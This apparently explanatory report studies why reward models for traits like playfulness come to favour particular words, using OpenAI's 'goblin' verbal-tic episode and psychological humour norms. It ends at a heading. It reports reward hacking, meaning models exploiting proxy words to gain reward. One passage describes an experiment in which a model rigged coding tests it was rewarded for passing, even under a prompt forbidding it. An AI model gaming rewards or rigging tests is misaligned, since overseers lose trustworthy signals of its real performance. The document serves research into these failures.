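# Why reward models for abstract traits favour a few words over the trait

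## What a trait reward is and what counts as a lexical proxy

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. Developers then shape how it answers people by scoring its replies and training it towards replies that score well. Some qualities are easy to score, such as whether a sum is right. Playfulness, warmth and humour are harder to score because they are abstract traits, meaning qualities of a whole reply that no single word determines. A score meant to measure one of these traits can end up depending on a few conspicuous words, and a model trained on that score then fills its replies with those words. OpenAI's models, for example, began mentioning goblins, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality.

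### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a scoring model to them. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the scoring model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

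Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. One of Lambert's examples can illustrate warmth. Someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A gentler one says that this "sounds really stressful" and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. A rater who wants warmth will pick the gentler reply, but the label will not record whether the rater chose it for the sensible advice or just for the word "stressful". The label may also reflect more than warmth. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that preference data often combine several aims, and that raters interpret guidelines the developers wrote.

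A reward model turns many such labels into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a reply. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to one prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to give the replies that raters chose a high probability of winning, by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round changes it much more than a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

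The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 2.3 means little by itself, and it is safe to compare scores only between replies to the same prompt. The formula also omits the annotator's reasons for preferring a reply. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator is using, for the kinds of replies in the sample. If one word appears mostly in winning replies, scoring replies for that word may fit the labels nearly as well as scoring them for the trait.

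Developers can also skip the fitting and prompt an existing language model, called an LLM judge, to score replies using written instructions. Under the instructions for the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, the judge should consider creativity and depth, among other things, and disregard length. A rubric is more specific, because it lists criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert prints one for a request to suggest obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, and another requires the reply to convey intrigue and mystery. The first can be checked by counting, but intrigue is an abstract trait, and including it in a rubric does not give the judge a way to recognise it.

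Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model-generated preferences have little noise but more bias. An LLM judge that associates some word with playfulness will presumably do so every time. The two kinds of scorer are otherwise similar. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics, including LLM judges, all score the quality of a text and are susceptible to spurious correlations. "Trait reward" is therefore a useful name for any score meant to measure an abstract trait, whichever kind of scorer produces it.

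In the reinforcement learning step, the model being trained is called the policy, and each reply it writes for scoring is called a rollout. The trait reward scores the rollouts, and the algorithm makes the words of better-than-average rollouts more probable and the words of worse ones less probable. Many implementations treat the entire reply as a single action, so a good score raises the probability of every word in it, including words that contributed nothing to the score. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting away from the starting model.

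### The substitution test

A lexical proxy is a word or phrase that raises the trait reward even when the trait stays the same. To test for one, a researcher can add or swap the word in a reply while keeping the trait fixed, then score the reply again to see whether the reward changes.

Suppose that someone asks why their phone loses charge overnight and that the developer wants playful answers. The replies and scores below are invented.

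| Version | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | "Your phone only pretends to sleep. Its apps sit up all night asking for news. Switch off background refresh and everyone gets some rest." | 1.2 |
| Joke with raccoon | The same, ending "and every raccoon gets some rest." | 2.0 |
| Plain | "Apps refresh in the background overnight, which uses power. Switch off background refresh in the settings." | 0.4 |
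| Plain with raccoon | The same, ending "in the settings, you raccoon." | 1.5 |

The joke is about apps that will not go to bed and has nothing to do with raccoons, so a careful reader would probably call the two joking versions equally playful. But adding the raccoon raises the score by 0.8 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula gives that version a 69% chance of being preferred. For this reward, "raccoon" is therefore a lexical proxy. The plain versions are more worrying. Adding a raccoon to the plain reply raises its score by 1.1 points, while adding a joke instead raises it by only 0.8, so the plain reply with a raccoon outscores the joke without one. A trait reward has collapsed when, across many prompts, its scores depend mainly on a few lexical proxies.

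The test works only if the swap leaves the trait unchanged. A reader who finds "every raccoon" funny in itself will object that the swap changed the playfulness too, and won't accept the pair as evidence. The test therefore needs people to judge the trait separately by comparing the two versions with some care, preferably without knowing which word is being tested.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why simply comparing the average score of replies that contain a word with the average of those that don't is misleading. If negative texts also contain more typos, for example, the comparison measures the effect of typos along with the effect of sentiment, and a reward model indifferent to sentiment can appear to respond strongly to it. Similarly, writers who mention raccoons may write better jokes. The quantity to measure instead is the average treatment effect, E[R(X,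 Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where R is the reward, X is a prompt, Y(1) is a reply with the attribute and Y(0) is an otherwise identical reply without it.

For a single word, an editor can often make that pair by hand. For a vaguer attribute, Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite the reply, but the model tends to make other changes too, such as fixing typos. They therefore rewrite twice, first flipping the attribute and then flipping it back, and compare the two rewrites so that both have had the same tidying. Their proof that the errors cancel assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. The second assumption is doubtful for humour, where a small change of rhythm can ruin the joke. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and uses approximations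 instead.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) runs the test in both directions, adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and counts success in both as stronger evidence. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises surface properties of the chosen reply, such as its formatting, tone or template-like expressions, and records whether it still outscores the rejected one. This shows whether those properties decided the result. Removing the 0.8 points for a raccoon would change which reply wins if the lead were half a point, but not if it were 3 points.

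### Neighbouring failures

Several better-known faults of reward models resemble lexical proxies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three of them with paired answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. Length bias rewards extra words, as when a one-line answer about heart health and stress loses to a long-winded paragraph with much the same substance. Format bias, which *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as different scores for the same content in different surface formatting, would favour the same benefits written as a numbered list. Unlike a lexical proxy, neither bias depends on particular words.

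Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user, for instance by opening a reply with praise for their insightful question about exercise. It comes closest to the subject of this report, because a stock compliment could well be a lexical proxy for warmth. But sycophancy is defined by the reply's stance toward the user, and a model can flatter in different words every time.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what a policy writes. A collapsed policy asked for a joke ten times writes the same one each time. A policy that has learned a lexical proxy might write ten different jokes that all include a raccoon. The proxy is a property of the reward, so it can exist before anyone trains a policy on that reward.

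### When the word is part of the joke

The substitution test can mislabel a word as a proxy, as with this reply, also invented: "Your phone lives like a raccoon. The house goes quiet, and up it gets to go through the bins." Replacing "raccoon" with "sheep" ruins the joke, so a good trait reward should fall. A tester who only swapped words and watched the score would wrongly call "raccoon" a proxy. The word is part of what makes this reply playful, whereas in "every raccoon gets some rest" it is a substitute for playfulness.

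*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of feature that researchers have called spurious, such as a director's name in a film review and the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" leaves a favourable review favourable, but deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even an ideal reader has to rely on it. The paper separates the two kinds by a feature's probability of necessity, which is the chance that changing the feature changes the correct label, and its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding it to an example that lacks it produces the label. The director's name scores low on both, while "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient.

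Swapping a word therefore shows only whether the scorer treats it as necessary, which is not a fault if the word is constitutive. To find out whether the scorer relies on the word alone, a tester has to keep the word and vary everything around it, as in the plain reply that ends "you raccoon". But the new surroundings bring new features with them. Joshi and colleagues show how much that can matter in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another and heavy word overlap is a misleading cue. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on a purpose-built challenge set and 93.6% of the time on examples from the ordinary evaluation data, even though the cue was the same in both. A single plain reply containing "raccoon" is thus weak evidence, and a tester needs many such replies, built in different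 ways.

Statistics alone also cannot separate the constitutive uses of a word from the spurious ones. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise, but the review stays favourable if "pizza" is replaced with "movie" and not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". Recognising this difference requires knowledge of how reviews work, and Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness must rely on such domain knowledge.

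There may be no rule for when a raccoon makes a reply playful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frank Sibley held in a series of articles that began in 1959 that aesthetic concepts, such as "delicate", "moving", "trite" and "sentimental", are not governed by rules or conditions, and that applying them takes taste or sensitivity. A vase may be delicate because of its thin walls and its curve, but no specification of walls and curves guarantees delicacy. "Playful" looks like a term of this sort. If it is, any list of approved or forbidden words will be wrong in some cases, and "lexical proxy" has to describe a word's relation to a particular reward rather than the word itself. "Raccoon" is a proxy to the extent that it raises the score of replies where careful readers find that it adds nothing.

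### Four claims

The usual explanation of why trait rewards come to favour a few words is a chain of four claims.

1. Raters lean on cues. When they judge a trait they go partly by surface features that they associate with it, such as a word, an emoji or a stock phrase.
2. The reward model learns the cues and gives credit for them where the trait is absent or unchanged.
3. Training amplifies the cues, until the policy uses them far more than anyone's original preference would justify.
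4. The habit spreads beyond the setting in which developers rewarded it.

Each claim can fail separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for all of them. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the claim about raters. In that study, human evaluators preferred texts with more of the words that models overuse after learning from human feedback. But the evaluators were not judging playfulness or warmth, and their demographics or the rating task itself might explain the preference.

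A reward model can learn a lexical proxy even if its raters make no mistakes. Suppose every rater recognises playfulness perfectly, but the playful replies in the dataset happen to contain more raccoons. The reward model can still learn to favour raccoons from those correct labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap between human and model preferences. On paired replies that differed in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The people who judged those pairs had not labelled the reward models' training data, where the chosen replies did lean towards some of the features, so the original raters may have favoured those features themselves. The results do show that you cannot infer a reward model's cues from a new panel's preferences.

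Raters may rely on cues that the reward model never learns. If one rater goes by emoji and another by exclamation marks, their errors average out over thousands of labels. With an LLM judge, there may be no separate reward model, so any cues the judge uses directly affect the score.

Amplification can also fail. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that appears in rollouts, so a reward may strongly favour the word "raccoon" without effect because the policy never writes it. Other parts of the reward may also outweigh the bonus for the word. A policy that learns the habit may still keep it to the setting where developers asked for playfulness, and some users may enjoy it there. To show that the habit has spread, one has to count the word in conversations where nobody asked for a playful reply, both before and after training.

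## The creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, and users soon complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led the company to check ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as recurring expressions that are "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. It did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so "goblin" may still have been rare. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

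### The Nerdy personality

The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. In a Hacker News thread titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one user reported getting "goblin" and "gremlin" once an hour. OpenAI found that the words were especially common in conversations with people who had chosen a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy.

Each personality has its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In the prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI instructed the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

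Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3% of mentions. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

Mentions had also grown fastest under the Nerdy personality. According to a chart in OpenAI's post, they rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

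OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly, but a model that had picked up goblin jokes from the internet would also make them mostly when asked to be playful. The growth in the word's use is harder to explain by an internet trend. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, it cannot alone explain a fortyfold rise, so something about the model must have changed.

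### The audit of the reward

OpenAI suspected that the creature words came from the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare the rewards that outputs from reinforcement learning had received, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against those for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, as it was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit.

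The 76.2% figure doesn't measure how much higher the creature outputs scored. A dataset counts towards it whether they led by a hundredth of a point or by three points, and in the other 23.8% they had no lead. OpenAI writes that it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, but gives no number. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the figure. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with a lead in 16, and 21 coin tosses give 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. If the datasets were independent, a larger number with the same split would make chance even less likely.

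The audit compared outputs for the same task, which removes differences between tasks. But the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and then even a perfect measure of playfulness would have favoured them. OpenAI does not report replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the same output.

Each mention of a goblin may also have been charming on its own, as OpenAI concedes a single "little goblin" could be. A reward computed separately for each reply doesn't account for how often the same joke appears in other replies, so even accurate scores could produce a tiresome model.

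### How the goblins left the Nerdy setting

The Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all "goblin" mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concludes that the use of these words had transferred from the Nerdy training.

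Mentions can rise by the same proportion but by very different amounts. If they rise from 2 to 8 per 100 replies under Nerdy and from 2 to 8 per 10,000 elsewhere, both rates have quadrupled, but a user without Nerdy will hardly notice. The result also seems inconsistent with the chart of deployed models, where mentions rose fortyfold under Nerdy and by only 64% under the default personality. OpenAI does not reconcile the two comparisons. The first follows a model during training, while the second covers real conversations across several releases, with whatever prompts users wrote.

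Its explanation for the spread is a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step is the one that could carry the word out of the Nerdy setting, since a model trained to imitate goblin-filled replies to ordinary prompts will learn to use the word in its own replies to such prompts. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It does not report what share of the data these examples made up. Nor does it report how a model behaves after training without them,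 which would test the loop directly.

In a related experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) fine-tuned small open models on generated replies that always mentioned a goblin. They used various system prompts, including the opening line of the Nerdy prompt. After training under a persona prompt alone, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of replies under that prompt and 0.4% under others. When the researchers first trained the models on goblin replies with no added system prompt, then repeated the persona training, the models mentioned goblins in 72.8% of replies under the persona prompt and 68.0% under others. The first stage alone had produced goblins in 46.4% of replies under other prompts, so the persona training added more than 20 percentage points under prompts it had not used.

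This fits OpenAI's loop fairly well. A habit learned under one persona may stay within that persona until the same words appear in the model's ordinary training examples, after which more persona training can spread them. But goblins appeared in every training reply in the experiment, far more often than they would in real SFT data, and the experiment used no reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also spread a habit without SFT. In another experiment, the group rewarded a small model for passing coding tests that it could rig, always under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model then rigged the tests in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. So the wide spread of the goblins does not alone prove that reused rollouts were responsible. The starting prompt probably matters as well. Across four trained behaviours, Zhao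 and colleagues found that habits tended to spread further from prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its default, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

### GPT-5.5 and the fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The drop does not show that the model had changed, because mentions would fall by about two-thirds without retraining if Nerdy's users moved to personalities with the lower rate. Northeastern Global News (2026) called the retirement a quick, short-term fix, and Riedl, a researcher it interviewed, expected the next fixation to be "something else that will probably just not go away".

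OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 and never offered Nerdy, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Its use of them therefore clearly did not depend on the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 may still have trained on the Nerdy reward, so it could have learned the words from the SFT data, the reward, or both.

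OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, prohibits mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. It suppresses the words without changing what the model learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

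Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training changes worked. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by October 2026, but Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from any developer. They describe OpenAI's September note on how GPT-6 Sol and Luna communicate, which addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing through side-by-side examples. These examples don't measure how often a word occurs.

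### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and the words, at least, were already in use. A language blogger's search of old chats, reported in Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), found the first "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, almost a year before GPT-5.1, in a conversation with GPT-4o. The word came up frequently in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared on 27 March. The search covered only one person's chats and gives no rate for either word.

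The blogger Ace Linguist suggests that the creature words may have come from Tumblr, a social network where people call themselves gremlins and "art goblins". OpenAI reportedly agreed a deal for Tumblr's data in 2024 and made another for Reddit's, but the blogger could not establish whether either set of data arrived in time to affect the models. Commenters on Hacker News suggested engineering slang instead, since programmers sometimes blame gremlins for unexplained faults. One engineer replied that they had never heard the phrase in 20 years at work.

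Either origin is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the word "goblin" had to appear in a few rollouts before any reward could make it more common. The internet explanation does not account for the steep rise in the word's use between one release and the next.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several other explanations that circulated shortly before OpenAI published its own. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. Others suggested that heavy training on code had taught the model to treat bugs as "cursed", and that this had developed into a wider verbal habit. The post also reproduces a statement from LM Arena, a platform that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. LM Arena confirmed from its own traffic that GPT models were using such words, and said it did not instruct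 them to avoid doing so.

The post then describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to get the models to mention goblins. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, five GPT models mentioned goblins twice in 50 replies, and GPT-5.5 never did in its ten. The post treats this as evidence against a fault in training from human feedback and leans towards coding personas as the cause. But ten replies are too few to tell, because a model that mentioned goblins in 5% of its replies would produce ten without one about 60% of the time. Several of the prompts also asked the model to name a creature or a favourite word, whereas OpenAI describes a habit of using creatures as metaphors.

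### What kind of reward it was

OpenAI describes the source of the problem only as a reward signal. It may have been a reward model trained on preference pairs or an LLM judge that compared each reply with the Nerdy prompt. If it was a reward model, the first thing to check would be whether goblins were more common in the preferred replies. If it was a judge, it could have picked up the link between playfulness and goblins in its own earlier training, without anyone labelling a goblin as playful. OpenAI calls the work "personality instruction-following training", which slightly suggests a judge, but a trained reward model could do the same job.

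OpenAI's account of the reward does not mention human raters, so it neither confirms nor refutes Alexander's guess about them. The case is evidence about what the reward favoured and what happened to the words afterwards, but it cannot support the claim that raters lean on cues.

OpenAI also does not explain why the favoured words were creatures. Part of the reason may be that people find some words funny in themselves, but that would not obviously explain the pigeons. The range of animals suggests that the model had learned a theme and not just one or two words. The published audit figure covers only "goblin" and "gremlin", so it is unclear whether the reward also favoured pigeons and raccoons or the model extended the habit to them by itself.

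## Which single words people rate as funny, and why

People find some words funny even without a joke around them, and they agree fairly well on which ones. Psychologists have published average funniness ratings for individual words, known as humour norms. These norms can help identify words that could serve as cues for playfulness.

### The humour norms

Engelthaler and Hills (2017), in *Humor norms for 4,997 English words*, had 821 English speakers rate words from 1 (humourless) to 5 (humorous) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 211 words. The first 11 were the same for everyone, from "drought" to "turd", to show the range of the scale. The other 200 were a separate random draw for each person, and about 33 people rated each word. Engelthaler and Hills asked participants to work rapidly and go by their first reaction.

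The average word scored 2.41, well below the scale's neutral point of 3. The highest scores went to "booty" (4.32), "tit" (4.25), "booby" and "hooter" (both 4.13) and "nitwit" (4.03). The lowest went to "rape" (1.18), "torture" (1.26), "torment" (1.30), "gunshot" (1.31) and "death" (1.32). Most of the top dozen are rude or insulting, but "waddle" (4.00) and "bebop" (3.93) are neither.

The norms partly measure how strongly a word reminds people of humour, as well as how amusing the word itself is. The instructions told raters to give a 5 to a word that was amusing or "likely to be associated with humorous thought or language", and the examples included "playful", "silly" and "whimsical". "Joke" scored 3.64, nearly three standard deviations above the average, though hardly anyone finds the word itself funny. Measuring association makes the norms more useful for explaining trait rewards, because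 cues also work by association.

To check how well raters agree, researchers split them into two random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. For the humour norms this split-half reliability was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Engelthaler and Hills also found a correlation of 0.60 between men's and women's ratings, and 0.63 between those of people aged 32 or under and those of older people. These correlations are so close to the one for a random split that sex and age can explain very little of the disagreement. Most of it must come from individual taste or chance.

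Ratings of some words still differ widely by sex or age. Women rated "giggle" 1.92 points higher than men did, and men rated "bondage" 1.55 points higher than women. Younger people rated "goatee" 1.49 points higher than older people did, and older people rated "caddie" 1.56 points higher than younger people. But a typical word had only about 14 male and 19 female raters, and with almost 5,000 words to compare, chance alone will produce some large differences.

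The same caution applies to "raccoon", one of the creature words that OpenAI's models overused. Men rated it 1.26 points higher than women did, the twelfth-largest gap in that direction. None of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll", "ogre", "raccoon" and "pigeon" is among the twelve funniest words in the norms. Their absence is weak evidence about any word that people may not have rated, because Engelthaler and Hills drew their list at random from 7,775 candidates and left out more than a third of them.

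Rarer words tended to be rated funnier, and rarity predicted the ratings better than any other property examined. Humour ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with word frequency in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. Words that take people longer to recognise also tended to score higher (0.27). With frequency held constant, the published correlations imply a modest preference for short words (about −0.19 for length). The raw correlation with length was only −0.06 because long words also tend to be rare.

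Pleasantness had a correlation of only 0.09 with funniness, probably because unpleasant words appear among both the least funny words ("torture") and the funniest ("twerp"). Emotional arousal, meaning how excited or agitated a word makes people feel, had a correlation of 0.05.

### Sound, spelling and meaning

Rare words may be funny because they are surprising. According to incongruity theory, one of the main explanations of humour, things are funnier the more they violate expectations. Invented words have no meaning, so researchers can use them to test this for spelling and sound alone. Live Science's *Scientists Wrote an Equation to Find the Funniest Word in English* describes a 2016 study in which students rated several thousand computer-generated nonwords. Those that looked least like English, such as "snunkoople" and "hablump", consistently scored highest. "Whong" and "focky" also scored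 very well, so a rude association can apparently make even a meaningless word funnier.

The psychologist Chris Westbury, a co-author of that study, then turned to real words. *Wriggly, Squiffy, Lummox, and Boobs* (Westbury and Hollis, 2019) modelled the humour norms statistically, using about 20 properties of each word. Some concern only the word's form, such as its length, how probable its letters and sounds are in English, and how closely it resembles other words. A 2018 Medical Xpress article of the same name reports that the letter k and the "oo" sound in "boot" were significantly more common in funny words than in unfunny ones. The "oo" sound appeared in nearly 20% of the funniest. Mental Floss gives "pubes", "nude" and "boobs" as examples, which shows how hard it is to separate a funny sound from a funny meaning.

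The other properties concern meaning. Westbury and Hollis used a computational model of language to measure each word's distance in meaning from various emotions and from six categories of funny word: sex, bodily functions, insults, swear words, partying and animals. A word's average distance from all six categories predicted its funniness better than its distance from any one of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word is 0.2 from insults and 0.9 from each of the other five categories, while another is 0.6 from all six. The first has an average distance of 0.78 and the second 0.6, so the second word scores better on the average even though it is not especially close to any category. Westbury's own example is "boobs", which relates to both sex and bodily functions.

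Westbury and Hollis report that their model predicted the norms, and new ratings for other words, more reliably than the original raters' split-half figure of 0.64. A model can exceed that figure by capturing only the raters' shared taste, because the figure compares the averages of two half-samples, which are noisy with only about 16 raters per word in each. The standard Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), turns a split-half correlation of 0.64 into a reliability of 0.78 for averages over all the raters. A perfect model of their shared taste would then have a correlation of about 0.88 with those full averages, the square root of 0.78.

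The words that a model scores as funniest can evidently depend a good deal on how its makers built it, even when its predictions are good overall. Westbury and Hollis ran two of their equations, both derived from the same human ratings, on more than 45,000 words. Both equations gave their lowest scores to words such as "violence" and "murder", but their top fives had no word in common. One had "upchuck", "bubby", "boff", "wriggly" and "yaps" at the top, and the other had "slobbering", "puking", "fuzz", "floozy" and "cackling".

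Besides surprising people, unusual sounds may suggest what a word means. Dingemanse and Thompson (2020), in *Playful iconicity*, studied words such as "waddle", "flop" and "zigzag", which seem playful and also sound like what they mean. Across more than 70,000 English words, they found that complex combinations of sounds went with both qualities, and they propose that an unusual structure underlies both. Some of the ratings were estimated rather than collected from people, so the figure of 70,000 overstates the amount of human evidence.

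According to Live Science, Westbury and Hollis concluded that the ideal funny word is "a short, infrequent word composed of uncommon letters" with a meaning that is insulting, profane, diminutive or related to good times. "Goblin" partly fits because it is short, fairly rare and usable as an insult, but it has neither a k nor an "oo". "Raccoon" has the "oo" and names an animal. "Pigeon" also names an animal but has neither sound. These findings make creature words plausible candidates for a playful cue, but they do not explain why a model would use them over "wriggly" or "floozy".

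### Personal favourites

Average ratings don't show how much people disagree about the funniest words. Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Humor in Word Embeddings*, studied those differences by showing participants six words or phrases at a time and asking them to click the funniest. This method is closer than a 1-to-5 scale to how developers collect preference pairs, although participants chose between words rather than whole replies.

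They started with 120,000 common words and phrases and showed each to at least three people, who could also say that none of the six was funny. Nobody chose 80,062 of them, about two-thirds. The paper takes this as further evidence that most words are not funny, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 58% of words would have gone unchosen after three showings even if people had clicked one of the six at random every time.

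The 8,120 most successful entries went into a second round, where at least 15 people saw each one. This produced a final list of 216. In the third round, 1,678 people each saw the whole list in 36 groups of six. They picked a winner from each group, then chose among their 36 winners in the same way until they had a single favourite.

Other participants marked 1,500 words, including the 216 finalists, for six features drawn from theories of humour: a funny sound, an unexpected combination of parts (as in "hippocampus"), informality, insult, sexual connotation and scatological connotation. Every feature correlated positively with funniness, and a funny sound had the highest correlation. The funniest words tended to have several of these features, much as Westbury and Hollis found with their six categories.

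Gultchin and colleagues also tested whether a word's funniness could be calculated from its embedding, a list of numbers that a computer learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Their embeddings had 300 numbers per word. Using the ratings by Engelthaler and Hills, they fitted one set of weights that turns any word's numbers into a predicted rating:

predicted rating = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₀₀v₃₀₀

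Here v₁ to v₃₀₀ are the word's numbers, w₁ to w₃₀₀ are the weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the embedding, and words further along it have higher predicted ratings. For an embedding trained on Google News, the predictions for words left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.675 with the human ratings. For three embeddings trained on much more text from the web, the correlation was about 0.73, which means the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in the ratings.

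These older embeddings gave a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas current language models take the surrounding text into account. Still, the result showed that a very simple scorer could learn to rank "nitwit" above "torture" from word statistics and a few thousand ratings, without processing any jokes.

People agreed much less about the 216 finalists than about the vocabulary as a whole. Nearly everyone finds "booty" funnier than "torture", but whether "kerfuffle" is funnier than "wanker" depends more on the person. In 60% of pairs of participants, neither person had chosen the other's favourite word even in the first set of screens. Random choices would have produced about 69%, so participants agreed only modestly more than they would have by chance.

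Those personal tastes were still partly predictable. Gultchin and colleagues represented each person's sense of humour as the average embedding of words that person had chosen. They then took two people with different favourite words, hid the favourites, and used the 35 other words each person had chosen to predict whose favourite was whose. They picked the matching with the smallest total squared distance between the favourites and the two averages. This was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65.0% with only five words per person, and rose to 78.1% when the test included only pairs of people whose choices had no overlap.

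The researchers also grouped participants by these averages, without using their age or sex, and found five clusters. In one, which was 70.3% female, people particularly liked "gobbledegook", "kerfuffle" and "razzmatazz". Another, which was 35.2% female and younger than average, tended to prefer sexual words. An older cluster preferred insults and scatological words. These differences are compatible with the small effect of sex and age in the humour norms, because the norms include thousands of dull or grim words that everyone rates low, whereas the clusters come from choices among words that had already proved funny. If developers recruited most of their raters from one such group, those raters might well favour different words from another group given the same instructions.

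A language model may not share its users' sense of which words are funny. In *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words*, Siew, Chang and Wong (2025) asked both GPT-4 and students in Singapore to rate 283 words and phrases unique to Singapore English, such as "paiseh" (embarrassed). GPT-4's ratings were generally close to the students' for pleasantness, arousal and concreteness, but much less so for humour. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may know the dialect better. Still, developers who use an LLM to score humour would do well to check its scores against ratings from people in the intended audience.

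### From words to pairs and jokes

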